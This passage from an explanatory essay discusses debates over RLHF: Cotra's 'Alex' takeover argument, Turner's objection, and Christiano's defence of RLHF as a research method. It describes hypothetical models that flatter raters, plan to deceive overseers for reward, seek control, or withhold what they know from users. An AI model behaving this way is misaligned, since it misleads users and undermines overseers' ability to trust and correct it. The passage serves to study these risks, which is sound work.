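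A more direct test would be to tell a flattering model that an unfamiliar kind of grader, one that penalizes flattery, will judge its next answer. If the model keeps flattering, it is probably following a habit. If it adapts to each new grader, even when that makes its answers worse for the user, it looks more like Alex.

The quirks can arise whoever is right, because raters can make a model more flattering even if it never aims at their approval. Turner's objection applies to the step from "deceiving raters would earn more reward" to "the model will plan to deceive raters". It has less force against Cotra's backup argument, in which Alex wants something other than reward and seeks control to get it. That argument still assumes the model has ambitious goals of some kind, and flattery is poor evidence of those.

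### Christiano's defence of RLHF

Cotra says that Paul Christiano influenced her views on alignment more than anyone else. He helped develop RLHF, worked on it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, and still defends that work, though he doesn't claim the method is sufficient. He expects simple versions to run into trouble because people find it hard to evaluate the consequences of a model's actions, and because a model might turn against its overseers too quickly for them to respond.

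His defence is that researchers needed to build the basic method before they could make progress on its failures, because it is hard to persuade people to work on a speculative flaw in a system nobody has built. More ambitious proposals also use much of the same technique. In debate, for instance, two models argue in front of a human judge, and they still have to be trained on expensive human judgments.

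Researchers can also use RLHF to produce failures on purpose, by training a model on the judgments of weak overseers and having stronger ones check the results. Wen and colleagues did something similar when they compared hurried evaluators' verdicts with more reliable answers. Because they published their code, other researchers could discover that the models in the reading experiment had not seen the full passages. Arguments about hypothetical systems are much harder to correct this way.

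One objection to RLHF is that it hides problems by removing behaviour that looks bad and leaving behaviour that only looks good. Christiano replies that researchers can still study models without RLHF, and that developers would otherwise cover up the same faults with other superficial fixes. This answers the worry that researchers would have nothing left to study, but it does less to address Cotra's fear that a company will see a model pass every test and release it before the research is done.

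Critics also say RLHF made chatbots more profitable and so sped up the development of dangerous systems. Christiano thinks imitation of good answers would have worked nearly as well, so RLHF made little difference to the pace. If he is right, some of the habits that people blame on RLHF might have appeared without it. Consistent with this, Ibrahim and colleagues used imitation to train models to be warm, and those models made more mistakes than the originals.

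Christiano and Cotra disagree more about how likely the worst outcome is than about RLHF. Cotra thinks a takeover is more likely than not if all three of her assumptions hold. Christiano thinks it is an open empirical question whether deceptive models will emerge despite simple countermeasures. He thinks existing arguments make this plausible but can't justify 90% confidence instead of 50%. He also suspects many of the difficulties arise only after models surpass people, perhaps long after, which would leave time to improve how people supervise them.

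He doesn't think all RLHF research helps with alignment, and wants it to address important failures. He singles out cases where a model appears to know something but doesn't tell the user. Sharma and colleagues found a small example in a reward model, which picked truthful answers to hard misconceptions more often when the user asked for the truth.
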